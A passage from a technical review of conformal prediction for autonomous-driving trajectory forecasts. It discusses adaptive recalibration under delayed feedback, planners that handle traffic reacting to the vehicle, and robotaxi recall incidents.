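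The proof makes no assumption about where the errors come from, so the bound holds even when forecasts overlap or road users react to each other. Both conditions cause false alarms in the detectors described earlier.

### An average over the whole drive

The bound of 0.38 limits errors in both directions, but for a vehicle that has just started, it is this large mainly because it allows for too few misses. Extra misses lower the level, which can fall only from 0.1 to −0.05. The first 50 updates can therefore include at most 0.15/0.05 = 3 misses more than the five the target permits, so the miss rate is at most 16%.

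A crossing later in the drive has less protection. Suppose the level has risen to 0.6 on a quiet road where small discs were enough, and the vehicle then reaches a junction where errors follow the same distribution as the stored scores. The first set there has a 60% chance of missing. On average, each update closes 5% of the gap between the level and 0.1, so the expected number of misses in the first 50 updates is about 14, or 28%. The miss rate over the whole drive is still near 10%, because the quiet road had ten fewer misses than the target permits while the level was rising. Misses can therefore cluster at the junction, where they matter most, without violating the guarantee.

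The developer also has to decide which forecasts share a level. A separate level for each road user starts over whenever a new one comes into view, and most road users are out of sight long before 1,000 updates. A single level for all traffic gets enough data, but its guarantee averages over cars, cyclists and pedestrians as well as over time.

Meeting the guarantee can also require sets too large for any planner to use. Three misses in a row lower a level of 0.1 to −0.035, and the next seven sets are the whole plane. Capping the size of the sets avoids this, but the proof then works only if the cap is at least as large as the worst possible error, which is large for a 6-second forecast. If the predictor expects a car to continue at 50 km/h but the driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops about 71 metres short of the predicted position.

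A smaller step size γ makes the sets steadier but slows their response. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the bound after 1,000 updates is 0.18. They also show that the γ minimising their bound on the error at a typical moment grows with the square root of the ideal level's rate of change, which nobody knows in advance.

The main test of ACI used share prices, with a 90% target for predictions of the next day's volatility, and measured coverage over two-year windows. With a fixed level, coverage strayed far from 90%, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, it stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. The four highlighted companies were those, out of twelve, for which the fixed level clearly failed, but ACI also did well on the other eight. Each two-year window contained 500 outcomes, though,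 and each outcome arrived before the next forecast.

### Six seconds late

A vehicle that makes ten forecasts a second, each 6 seconds ahead, always has 60 forecasts whose outcomes it does not yet know. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version of ACI that handles this delay. When a forecast's outcome arrives, the method adjusts the level used for that forecast and applies the adjusted level to the forecast the vehicle is making at that moment. Forecasts 1, 61 and 121 therefore share one level, which is updated from each to the next, forecasts 2, 62 and 122 share another, and so on.

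The result is 60 separate ACI sequences, each with its own bound. Together they give an overall bound 60 times as large as without the delay, or 1,140/*T* in the running example. After 1,000 updates this bound is more than 1, so it rules out nothing. It falls to 0.019 after 60,000 updates, or 100 minutes of driving.

Keeping separate sequences prevents one kind of overreaction. Suppose a driver turns unexpectedly, and all the forecasts from the two seconds before the turn miss. If the vehicle kept a single level, it would register 20 misses in a row, all from sets drawn before any of the misses had been observed. The level would fall from 0.1 to −0.8 and need 160 hits to get back to zero, so for 16 seconds the vehicle's sets would cover the whole plane. With 60 sequences, the misses fall in 20 different ones, and each of those levels drops only to 0.055. As a side effect, the vehicle draws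 larger sets for two seconds in every six, and this pattern takes 54 seconds to disappear.

El Halabi and Brandt tested the method on artificial sequences of errors, with a coverage target of 90%. When errors were independent and their distribution never changed, the delay made no difference. After an abrupt change, coverage fell further when the delay was longer. The next table shows how many updates coverage stayed below 89% after the spread of the errors increased, with coverage measured over the latest 100 outcomes.

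| Errors multiplied by | Delay of 5 updates | Delay of 20 | Delay of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 158 | 216 | 243 |
| 2 | 162 | 195 | 223 |
| 3 | 138 | 158 | 158 |
| 8 | 165 | 155 | 143 |

El Halabi and Brandt conclude that delay affects the depth of the dip more consistently than its duration. That is true of the table as a whole, but not of the top two rows, which are closest to the growth in errors that researchers have measured between cities. In those rows, a longer delay clearly prolonged the dip. At ten updates a second, 243 updates take about 24 seconds.

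A vehicle would probably do worse than these figures. El Halabi and Brandt picked the best step size for each delay after seeing the results, with larger steps for the longest delays, but a developer has to choose the step size beforehand. The longest delay in this experiment was also only 40 updates, while a 6-second forecast has a delay of 60.

The age of the stored scores also affects recovery speed. When errors shifted in one direction, keeping the latest 100 scores instead of the latest 250 sped up recovery in 24 of 28 comparisons. When the spread of the errors increased, the longer list was faster in 27 of 35. The two lists also used different step sizes, which may have contributed to these differences.

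A delay does less harm when conditions last longer. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the *memory* of the errors, the time over which past errors still help predict new ones. In sequences where each error resembled the one before, adaptation improved the prediction sets if the delay was shorter than the memory. With longer delays, the best step size was close to the smallest available. The ratio of delay to memory was a poorer guide when errors switched at random between two regimes. If the same pattern holds on the road, ACI could adapt to a snowstorm that lasts all afternoon, but a 6-second delay would be too long for it to adapt to a driver's sudden decision to turn.

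Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, use the same staggering to cover a whole planning horizon at once. They keep one threshold for each step of the horizon and update the thresholds in rotation as the delayed outcomes arrive. The score is the largest error that builds up over any part of the horizon, so a single hit means that the bound held throughout. They also adjust the threshold directly instead of the working level:

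new threshold = old threshold + η(err − α)

For a score in metres, α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, a miss raises the threshold by 45 centimetres and a hit lowers it by 5. This rule never requires an infinite threshold, but its bound on the miss rate includes the largest possible score, so the bound is weak when extreme errors are possible.

Their experiment concerns a different prediction problem, the effect of wind on a simulated quadcopter's own flight. The target was to keep the error within the bound 90% of the time. The method achieved 98.8% while a neural network learned to predict the wind's effect, and 94.0% with the learning switched off. Without learning, however, the safety margin grew so large that the quadcopter could not fly through a gap between two obstacles. A method with no conformal step kept the error within its bound only half the time, and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. These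 flights lasted about five seconds at 20 updates a second, so each of the ten thresholds changed only about ten times, and the long-run guarantee has little bearing on results over such a short period.

### Planning around a moving obstacle

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) describes an early use of ACI in planning. Unlike the earlier planner by Lindemann and colleagues, this one calibrates on its most recent errors in predicting the agent in front of it and allows that agent to react to the vehicle.

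The planner keeps a separate level for each step of its horizon. To avoid waiting, it updates the level for ten steps ahead, for example, by checking whether the latest ten-step threshold would have covered the error of the forecast made ten steps ago. But the planner relies on that threshold to cover the error of the latest forecast, which can't be measured for another ten steps. The two conditions are the same only for forecasts one step ahead, so Dixit and colleagues prove coverage and safety only for those. Their planner runs 20 times a second, so one step lasts 0.05 seconds.

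They tested it in simulations of a drone dodging a flying frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each permitted failure rate. One alternative estimates uncertainty by resampling past errors (the bootstrap), and the other assumes that errors follow a normal distribution.

| Permitted failure rate | Method | Runs with a feasible plan | Feasible runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ACI | 80.9% | 100% |
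| 5% | Bootstrap | 90.3% | 100% |
| 5% | Normal errors | 97.6% | 100% |
| 2.5% | ACI | 83.8% | 99.2% |
| 2.5% | Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% |
| 2.5% | Normal errors | 97.1% | 100% |

ACI let the drone take a smaller detour. At the 5% level, the drone passed the frisbee at 55% of the distance that the bootstrap method kept, and at 64% of the distance with normal errors. However, the planner found no feasible plan in 16% to 19% of runs, and the success rates exclude those runs. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the size of the sets when the step size is too large, and they suggest a backup controller for such moments. A planner that failed this often on the road would need the backup frequently.

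The drone used only about the last 30 errors, so at a permitted failure rate of 2.5% the method already has to use the largest of them. Dixit and colleagues also cap the sets, using a physical limit on how much an obstacle can accelerate within one step. That limit is small over a twentieth of a second, so the capped sets stay small, but over 6 seconds the limit would be close to the 71 metres calculated above.

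*When World Models Lie* (2026) uses ACI in a safety check for a *world model*, a network that learns to simulate how its surroundings will develop. The score is the error in the network's internal representation, so the long-run guarantee applies to that representation. A developer still has to show that a small error there means a small error in metres.

### A test on Argoverse

*CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, 2025) applied online recalibration to recorded traffic. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates how uncertain each prediction is from its similarity to known examples. The Gaussian process takes the path from an existing predictor as its best guess and learns a spread σ around it. CUQDS trains the predictor and the Gaussian process together, with a penalty that keeps σ small. It then sets the prediction interval to the predicted position plus or minus *q*σ and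 adjusts *q* as outcomes arrive. The adjustment rule is almost the same as Cherenson and Panagou's, but it uses the average miss rate so far instead of the latest outcome.

The method was tested on the first version of Argoverse, with a 90% coverage target. The comparison includes SPCI, an earlier method that relies on a learned estimator.

| Predictor | Gaussian process without recalibration | SPCI | CUQDS |
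|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 60.3% | 70.5% | 83.2% |
| LaneGCN | 49.7% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| LBA | 57.0% | 60.2% | 72.1% |
| LBF | 56.9% | 61.4% | 71.6% |

CUQDS had the highest coverage with every predictor and reduced prediction errors by about 7% on average, but its coverage never reached the 90% target. Its miss rates were 17% to 28%, roughly two to three times the permitted 10%. The test set had 39,472 cases, which is enough for a long-run guarantee to take effect.

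The averaging may explain part of the shortfall, because the record of misses begins with the validation data, which also has 39,472 cases. If 10% of those were misses, another 100 in a row would raise the average by only about 0.2 percentage points, and the threshold would barely change. In ACI, each miss has the same effect however long the vehicle has been driving.

It is also doubtful that the test data had shifted. Huang and colleagues assume a shift, but their split does nothing to create one. They trained on most of the official training set, validated on the rest and tested on the official validation set. Both sets cover the same two cities, Miami and Pittsburgh.

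Even their strongest evidence of a change in traffic is weak. Ordinary split conformal prediction, with a fixed threshold from the validation data, covered only 40.2% of test cases with LaneGCN. It would have covered about 90% if validation and test cases were exchangeable. For scores with a Rayleigh distribution, a fall from 90% to 40% means that the scores grew by a factor of 2.1, whereas prediction errors on the Shifts dataset grew by only 15% to 40% when the predictor moved to other cities. Sun and Yu also got 90.2% coverage on Argoverse with a fixed calibration. A fault in the calibration could produce the same 40.2%, for example if the network had already trained on some of the validation cases and made unusually small errors on them. The improvement to 74.6% therefore shows only that updating the threshold can repair some of a bad calibration, whatever caused it.

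The experiment also updates the method's threshold after every prediction as if the true path were already known, although Argoverse forecasts extend 3 seconds into the future. The test cases are separate short recordings, not one continuous drive, so their order may not resemble the order in which a vehicle would meet them.

### Changing the shape of the sets

All of these methods make a set larger or smaller but keep its shape. This is wasteful if new conditions push errors in one direction. Suppose a disc with a radius of 2.4 metres covers 90% of cases, and then every error shifts 2 metres to the left. A disc centred on the prediction would now need a radius of about 3.6 metres to cover 90%, which more than doubles its area. The old disc would still cover 90% if its centre moved 2 metres to the left.

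*AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) also lets the shape change, fitting a new one at regular intervals. At every step, the method runs several ACI rules with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have recently done well.

1. Give each past error a weight that falls with its age. The weights fall quickly if the ACI rules with large steps have been doing best, since this suggests that traffic is changing fast.
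2. Estimate where the weighted errors are densest, and keep the region that holds about 90% of them.
3. Draw the smallest convex shape around that region. The new score measures how far an error lies inside or outside this shape.
4. Recompute the scores of recent cases with the new shape, and rerun the ACI updates on them as if the vehicle had used that shape all along.

Changing the shape changes the scores, but the old working level suits the old scores, so coverage can jump. Tumu and colleagues call this "coverage shock". To address it, the last step replays recent cases, which gives the ACI rules a level that fits the new scores before the vehicle relies on them.

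In tests on robotics tasks in which other agents changed their behaviour, the environment changed or sensors deteriorated, the method kept its target coverage with smaller regions than methods that adapt only the threshold. Its theoretical guarantee is narrower than ACI's. The proof that the shape settles assumes that the distribution of errors also settles, and the proof of long-run coverage requires the corrections from the replay to average out to zero. Neither condition would hold for a vehicle that keeps moving between different kinds of traffic. Fitting a shape also takes more data than setting a single number, so the method has to rely on older errors even when they may no longer be relevant.

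### Fewer false warnings in unfamiliar conditions

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses ACI to warn of danger. Its monitor predicts the margin by which a vehicle will satisfy a safety rule. If the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle, the margin is the smallest predicted gap minus 2 metres. ACI puts an interval around that prediction, so the monitor can allow for the possibility that a small positive margin may turn out to be negative.

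The monitor does not try to detect unfamiliar conditions as such. Lin and colleagues justify this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass until the system's movements looked nothing like the training data, but the controller still kept the pole upright in many of these cases.

ACI alone would make the monitor overcautious in new conditions, because the intervals widen to cover the larger errors and more of them include a violation. The monitor therefore also keeps learning, with a set of predictors for different conditions that it switches between while running. Better predictions allow smaller intervals. In two case studies, one with a small model car and fixed obstacles and one with a racing car among moving ones, ACI met its long-run target where other methods of estimating uncertainty did not. Adding the new predictors recovered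 some of the precision lost with ACI, while the monitor still caught most violations in time. The experiments assume perfect knowledge of the map and of every obstacle's position, so they omit perception errors, which would affect both the forecasts and the outcomes used to update ACI.

### Adapting without outcomes

None of these methods can correct a set during the first 6 seconds in new traffic, because no 6-second forecast made there has an outcome yet. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) describes a method that adjusts the sets by the entropy of the network's predictions, so it can respond without waiting for outcomes. A second version also updates the network on the new inputs. The paper reports that both versions restored the intended error rate under a wide range of shifts without making the sets very large.

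Without observed outcomes, this method loses ACI's coverage guarantee. ACI works because a run of misses always enlarges the sets, whatever the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. This method can't detect misses, so sets that are too small can stay too small indefinitely. Like other methods that use only inputs from the new traffic, it can't correct for changed behaviour. Entropy can even fall in unfamiliar places, as the ensemble's did in the INTERACTION test.

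## Simulation: altered traffic and traffic that reacts to the vehicle

In a replayed recording, other road users don't react to a new planner. If the vehicle brakes early or edges forward, pedestrians still walk as they did when they were recorded. A simulator can make them respond, and it lets the experimenter choose the kind and size of the shift. Because the simulated ego vehicle drives using its own prediction sets, researchers can also measure collisions and lost time in addition to coverage misses.

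### A planner tested without a shift

Lindemann and colleagues tested their conformal planner without distribution shift in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car had to get through an intersection while four pedestrians walked between random points at random speeds. The researchers recorded 2,600 sets of pedestrian paths, using 1,000 to train a neural network, 1,500 to calibrate and 100 to test. Twice a second, the car predicted the pedestrians' positions over the next 5 seconds, drew discs around the predicted positions and planned again.

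The target was to keep a set distance from every pedestrian throughout at least 95% of runs. The car came too close in one run out of 100. The pedestrians followed prerecorded paths, so the car could not influence them, and the assumption that rules out policy-induced shift held by construction.

The tested planner differed from the one in the proof. Each run lasted 60 steps, but the Bonferroni correction covered only 30 because calibration data were scarce. Over 60 steps, the same correction guarantees 90% instead of 95%. For each look-ahead time, the researchers also used the smallest of the thresholds they had calculated for different moments of the run, and they let the planner relax the distance rule when it couldn't find a path otherwise. One failure in 100 runs is a good result, but because of these differences it doesn't confirm the theorem, although the paper says it does.

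In a simpler simulation with three pedestrians, the vehicle did better when it replanned at every step. The discs for the last moments of a long forecast are large, but they shrink as those moments approach, so later plans can use smaller discs. The planner minimizes an objective that rises with speed and, indirectly, with the distance travelled. This objective averaged 367 with replanning and 414 when the vehicle followed its first plan to the end. The first set of discs contained the whole path in 498 of 500 test cases, well above the 95% target, as expected with a Bonferroni correction.

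### Altered traffic and a learned budget

*When Environments Shift* adds a shift that the experimenter controls. Its planner estimates a shift budget with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to generate realistic data by removing noise step by step. The method requires a measurable property of the traffic, such as density.

1. Record traffic under several values of this quantity, and train the diffusion model to generate prediction errors for any given value.
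2. On the road, measure the quantity for a short time.
3. Generate 500 to 1,000 artificial errors for the measured value, and calibrate on them.
4. Add a margin for the difference between artificial and real errors.

The margin comes from one of two estimates. The first compares artificial errors with a small sample of real ones. The second uses a bound calculated from how accurately the diffusion model removes noise from held-out data.

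The test used a corridor with two lanes and two moving obstacles, one coming towards the ego vehicle in its own lane. The simulator used ORCA, a rule by which agents adjust their speeds to avoid each other. In the calibration traffic, both obstacles kept to their lanes, half a unit from the centre line. In the mildest of ten altered environments they drifted almost to the centre line, and in the most extreme they ended about 0.2 units beyond it. The vehicle identified the environment from the obstacles' sideways speed.

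The study compared four planners, all with a 90% coverage target. The planner with fixed calibration data often violated the safety distance if it planned only once, at the start. The planner that used artificial errors without a margin still had some violations. With either margin, coverage reached the target in all ten environments and the vehicle almost never came too close. Low coverage didn't always lead to collisions, because replanning replaced each bad forecast before the vehicle had fully acted on it. This prevented many violations even for the planners whose coverage had dropped.

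The guarantee has a gap because the bound limits the *2-Wasserstein distance*, which is based on the average squared movement of scores, but the planner treats it as a limit on the largest movement. In the running example with a 2.4-metre disc, suppose 9% of errors, all near the edge of the disc, grow by 1 metre. The 2-Wasserstein distance is then at most √0.09 = 0.3 metres. Adding 0.3 metres to the radius would leave coverage at about 86%, even though the shift is within the bound.

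The ten environments also suited the method, because the diffusion model was trained on every second one, and four of the five unseen environments therefore lay between two it had trained on. The method estimates the margin for an unseen environment from its nearest neighbours, which works in such cases but not for traffic unlike any in the recordings. Speed is another limit. Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step, and generating the errors raised this to as much as half a second. The paper describes this as fast enough for real use, but half a second is four times the simulation's time step of an eighth of a second.

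### When uncorrected sets also meet the target

A simulated shift can also fail to reveal a problem because the method was already more conservative than necessary. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* gives an example from aviation. A monitor predicts an aircraft's next five heights and calculates a lower bound on its margin above 60 feet, which should hold in at least 80% of cases. To create a shift, the researchers raised the standard deviation of random noise in the height from 3 to 3.5 feet.

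The monitor's direct method, which uses a single score for the whole rule, fell below the 80% coverage target without a correction and met it with a total variation budget of 0.142. The indirect method calibrates a region for each of the five heights, so that all five regions contain the true heights at the same time in 80% of cases, and then takes the lowest point. It met the target with and without the correction.

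A rough calculation shows why, assuming that the aircraft is climbing so steeply that only the first height can be the lowest, and that errors are independent and normally distributed. For all five regions to hold in 80% of cases, each has to hold in 95.6%. Half of the misses are heights above the region, which don't violate the bound on the margin, so that bound holds in about 98% of cases. When the noise grows by a sixth, this falls to about 96%, still far above the 80% target. The direct method starts at the target, so the same increase in noise lowers its coverage to about 76%.

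The indirect methods also exceeded the target in a second test, in which a robot arm had to pick up a box from positions shifted by a centimetre in each direction. In driving, a planner would have the same reserve whenever it requires every predicted position to stay inside its disc but only the closest approach matters. A planner that passes such a test may have been too cautious before the shift, and a larger shift could still use up its reserve.

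### How caution changes the errors

None of these tests includes shifts that the vehicle causes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a pedestrian who walks at 0.5 metres per second and also moves away from the car. The speed of this retreat is 1/(1 + *d*²) metres per second at a distance of *d* metres, which gives 0.5 at 1 metre and 0.2 at 2 metres. The predictor deliberately ignores the retreat, so its error, apart from a little random noise, is how far the retreat has moved the pedestrian off course.

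A simplified version of this simulation shows how the radius and the error depend on each other. Suppose the car must keep 0.8 metres from the pedestrian, adds the disc's radius *r* to be safe, and stays at that distance for 2 seconds. The error is then 2/(1 + (0.8 + *r*)²). This formula ignores that the retreat itself widens the gap. After each round, the developer measures the error and uses it as the next radius.

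| Round | Radius used | Distance kept | Resulting error | Inside the disc? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0.80 m | 1.22 m | No |
| 2 | 1.22 m | 2.02 m | 0.39 m | Yes |
| 3 | 0.39 m | 1.19 m | 0.82 m | No |
| 4 | 0.82 m | 1.62 m | 0.55 m | Yes |
| 5 | 0.55 m | 1.35 m | 0.71 m | No |
| 6 | 0.71 m | 1.51 m | 0.61 m | Yes |

A large disc makes the car keep its distance, so the pedestrian hardly reacts and the measured errors are small. The next disc, sized from those errors, is small, so the car drives closer and the pedestrian retreats further than anyone did in the calibration data. Every second disc is too small because its size comes from pedestrians who had more room. In this case the radius settles at about 0.65 metres, where it matches the errors that result from using it.

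The radius may not settle on a single value. If the car stays close for 8 seconds instead of 2, the pedestrian reacts four times as strongly, and the radius ends up alternating between 0.6 and 2.7 metres. More calibration data would not help, because each measurement is already accurate for the round in which the developer makes it.

The full simulation shows the same failure. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated after every round with no other precaution, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius stopped changing. Discs calibrated only once had a radius of about 0.54 metres and also covered almost nobody. Coverage fell this far because the simulated pedestrians are nearly identical. Random noise moves them by only about 0.1 metres in each direction over the 5 seconds, so a disc that is too small misses almost all of them.

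The pedestrian only ever moves away from the car, so leaving the disc usually widens the gap between them. These misses would be far more dangerous if the pedestrian reacted by stepping forward.

### Small updates with a margin

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circular dependency by limiting how much the *policy* can change from one round to the next. A policy here is the sequence of control inputs that the planner chooses.

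1. Start with a radius large enough to be safe whatever the car does.
2. Drive with the resulting policy many times and record the errors. Calculate a threshold *q* from them, as in split conformal prediction but at a slightly stricter level.
3. Work out the most that a pedestrian's path could change if the car switched to a new policy. The assumption is that it changes by at most β times the largest change in any control input.
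4. Choose a new radius that is at least *q* plus this possible change.
5. Replan with the new radius, and repeat.

Step 4 contains a circle of its own, because the new policy depends on the new radius. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the condition. The other assumes a limit on how strongly the planner reacts to the radius. Multiplying that limit by β gives a number κ, the most that errors can change for each metre of change in the radius. The condition becomes

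new radius ≥ *q* + κ × |new radius − old radius|

If *q* is no larger than the old radius and κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

new radius = (*q* + κ × old radius) / (1 + κ)

In a test with simulated quadcopters, the first radius was 8 metres, *q* was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The new radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five rounds, the radius was 1.02 metres. If *q* exceeds the old radius, the new radius is instead (*q* − κ × old radius)/(1 − κ). This is larger than *q* because enlarging the disc may itself cause a further reaction.

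In every round, including the early ones, coverage under the new policy is guaranteed to be at least 90%, with 95% confidence over the calibration data. In the pedestrian simulation, coverage stayed at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres and the car got closer to its goal.

The coverage guarantee requires only that κ is below 1, but the proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3 and assumes that calibration noise becomes negligible. In the quadcopter test, the radius settled even though κ was 0.6.

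The weak point is β. The paper's formula for it assumes that the effect of a changed input can grow at every time step. With the numbers from the pedestrian simulation, and assuming that the car never comes closer than 0.8 metres, the formula gives a β of about 190. If the car changed its speed by 0.1 metres per second, the margin would have to be 19 metres, yet in 5 seconds the car can push this pedestrian by at most 5 metres. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore also allow developers to estimate β from data. This makes the margin much smaller, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

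The quadcopter test provides little evidence about policy-induced shift, because the five other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions alongside others that did the same, and every method, corrected or not, avoided collisions in all runs. The test calculates a radius for each of the five aircraft and uses the largest, which guarantees 90% coverage for each one separately but only 50% for all five at once. Measured coverage still stayed above 90%.

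The procedure would also be hard to follow with a real fleet. In the pedestrian simulation, each round repeats the same crossing 1,000 times, with the same starting positions and with controls fixed for the next 5 seconds. Real crossings differ, so a developer would have to pool many kinds of them and keep the policy constant until it had collected enough data.

### Recalibrating until nothing changes

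*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) addresses the circular dependence between the prediction sets and other agents' behavior by calibrating repeatedly. Binny and Dixit start with a planner that leaves no margin for prediction errors. They record how the other agents behave, calibrate the sets, and drive with the new sets, repeating these steps until the thresholds stop changing. The errors used for calibration then come from agents who were reacting to the same policy that the vehicle will use.

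Convergence follows from *Banach's fixed-point theorem*. If a step always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating it leads to a single fixed point. Here, each step consists of calibration, which turns a distribution of paths into thresholds, and driving, which turns those thresholds into a new distribution of paths. Each part has a constant that limits how much it can magnify a difference, and the theorem applies if the product of the two constants is below 1. In the simplified pedestrian example, the reaction near the fixed point scales differences by a factor of about 0.6 when the car stays close for 2 seconds and 1.05 when it stays close for 8, so only the first case settles.

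Binny and Dixit argue that the constant for calibration is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That is too optimistic for the 1-Wasserstein distance they use, which measures average movement. Suppose that 90.5% of errors are 1 metre and the rest, from drivers who turn unexpectedly, are 5 metres. The 90% threshold is then 1 metre. If another 1% of drivers turn unexpectedly, the average movement is 0.04 metres, but the threshold rises to 5 metres. That 4-metre increase is 100 times the average movement, so the constant would have to be at least 100. Traffic with distinct manoeuvres can easily produce such gaps between small and large errors.

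Smoothing makes convergence easier, and Binny and Dixit also smooth their sets between rounds. In the 8-second pedestrian example, setting each new radius to the average of the old radius and the measured error ends the alternation, and the radius settles at about 1.4 metres within four rounds. The update rule of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues has a similar effect when it shrinks a disc, because it is a weighted average of the old radius and the new threshold.

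Until the thresholds settle, the guarantee applies to how agents behaved in the previous round, not the next, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator or on a closed track. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal planners.

### Reweighting and calibration by region

A developer may want to predict how a new policy will perform before anyone drives with it. *Off-policy conformal prediction* does this by applying the weights from weighted conformal prediction to the vehicle's decisions. It weights each recorded case by the probability that the new policy would make the recorded decision, divided by the probability that the old policy would make it. Suppose the recording vehicle edged forward at 20% of merges and waited at the rest, and the new policy edges forward at half of all merges. The weights are then 2.5 for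 edging forward and 0.625 for waiting, the same as for turning and straight cars in the running example.

If the weights are right, the sets have the target coverage under the new policy from the first drive. This requires other drivers to react to a given decision as they did before. It also requires that the old policy sometimes made each decision the new one might make, and that the probability of each is known. Many planners always make the same decision in the same situation, so their recordings contain no examples of the alternatives.

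The weights also become unstable over several decisions because they multiply. For a single decision, the effective sample size is again 64% of the recorded cases. With ten independent decisions along a path, it falls to 0.64¹⁰, or about 1.2%, so 1,000 recorded paths give an effective sample size of about 12. The method is therefore better suited to a single choice, such as whether to enter a gap, than to 6 seconds of continuous steering.

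*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes the vehicle's plan in the predictor's input. The predictor can then give one forecast for a pedestrian if the car brakes and another if it doesn't. If the input includes everything the pedestrian reacts to, a change of policy changes which inputs occur but not the errors for a given input, so the policy-induced shift becomes a covariate shift.

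To handle this covariate shift without weights, Wang and colleagues divide the inputs into regions and calibrate in each one. The new policy may still produce a different mix of inputs within a region, so they bound the effect by assuming that the error distribution changes by at most *L* in total variation distance per unit of distance between inputs. In a region whose most distant points are Δ apart, the error distribution can then shift by at most *L*Δ. For a 90% target, they set the threshold at the 0.9 + *L*Δ quantile of the region's scores.

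The regions must be small enough to keep *L*Δ below 0.1, or the threshold becomes infinite. This is hard when the input contains both parties' positions and a sequence of planned controls. Splitting the range of each of only ten input variables in half creates 1,024 regions. If *L*Δ were 0.05, each region would need at least 19 calibration cases for a finite threshold, or about 19,500 in total even if the cases were spread evenly. Halving each variable's range again would multiply the number of regions by 1,024. The developer also has to know *L*.

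Planning also becomes harder, because the discs change size abruptly when a plan crosses from one region into another. Wang and colleagues use two nested loops. The inner loop improves the plan with the discs held fixed, and the outer loop updates the discs to match the new plan. They prove that the procedure ends after finitely many steps, sometimes with a fallback plan that is safe but not optimal. In simulations with several pedestrians, the method succeeded in more than 99.5% of runs and kept a higher average speed than the comparison methods.

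The main practical difference between the four approaches is when their guarantee begins.

| Approach | When coverage is guaranteed | What the developer must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Small updates (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | In every round, for the whole path | How far a change of plan can move each person |
| Repeated recalibration (Binny and Dixit) | Once the thresholds have settled, at each look-ahead time | Differences shrink from round to round |
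| Reweighting by policy | From the first drive | The probability of each decision under both policies |
| Calibration by region (Wang and colleagues) | From the first drive, at each time step | How quickly errors change with the situation and the plan |

### Do simulated road users react as people do?

The agents in these simulations don't misjudge gaps, look at phones or insist on going first. The simulated pedestrian who retreats from the car never stops, waits or hurries across. The retreat depends only on distance, so a parked car has the same effect as one approaching at speed from the same distance. In the tests by Binny and Dixit, the other agents use the same kind of planner as the ego vehicle, but without the safety margin. *When Environments Shift* uses obstacles that follow ORCA and leaves their reactions to the ego vehicle for future work.

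People also make yes-or-no decisions, which affect the remedies differently. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb might cross only if the car approaches slightly more slowly. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, that small change in the car's speed can shift the pedestrian's position after 3 seconds by 4.2 metres. No useful value of β allows for this, so the method of small updates loses its guarantee or needs a very large margin.

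Such decisions are less of a problem for assumptions about the whole distribution. If 2% more pedestrians cross because of the change in speed, the average movement is only 0.02 × 4.2 ≈ 0.08 metres, and the total variation distance is 0.02. Calibration by region can compensate by raising the quantile by two percentage points. Repeated recalibration may also work, unless the extra crossings move the threshold across a gap between small and large errors.

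A developer can partly check a simulator's realism by running the same predictor on simulated and recorded traffic and comparing the errors. Similar errors would show that the simulated agents move like people around the recording vehicle, but not that they react like people to a different driving policy, because the recordings contain no such reactions. Testing those reactions requires driving with the new policy, or at least deliberately varying the old one.

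Reactions may also change over months. If pedestrians learn that a certain make of vehicle always gives way, more of them may step out in front of it, even when it drives as before. A predictor that takes the vehicle's plan as an input would not detect the change, because the positions and the plan would be the same. Simulated pedestrians that follow a fixed rule have no memory of earlier encounters, so none of these tests could have produced this kind of shift.

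## Incident reports from robotaxis

Real streets contain situations that none of these simulations included. In December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other, because their software mispredicted how it would move while a tow truck pulled it backwards. The details are public because companies file recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In each report, the company describes the defect, the events that revealed it and the repair. Robotaxi companies own their vehicles, so a recall usually means a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

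### A speeding car and an articulated bus

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, the robotaxi unit of General Motors, was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi braked hard mid-turn. The other car instead left the turning lane, drove straight and hit the robotaxi's rear right side.

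A prediction set with one region for turning right and another for going straight could have contained the car's actual path. Such a set might not have prevented the crash, because the robotaxi was already in the junction and may have had no safe path between the two regions. Cruise described the decision as a choice between two risks. The police considered the speeding driver most at fault.

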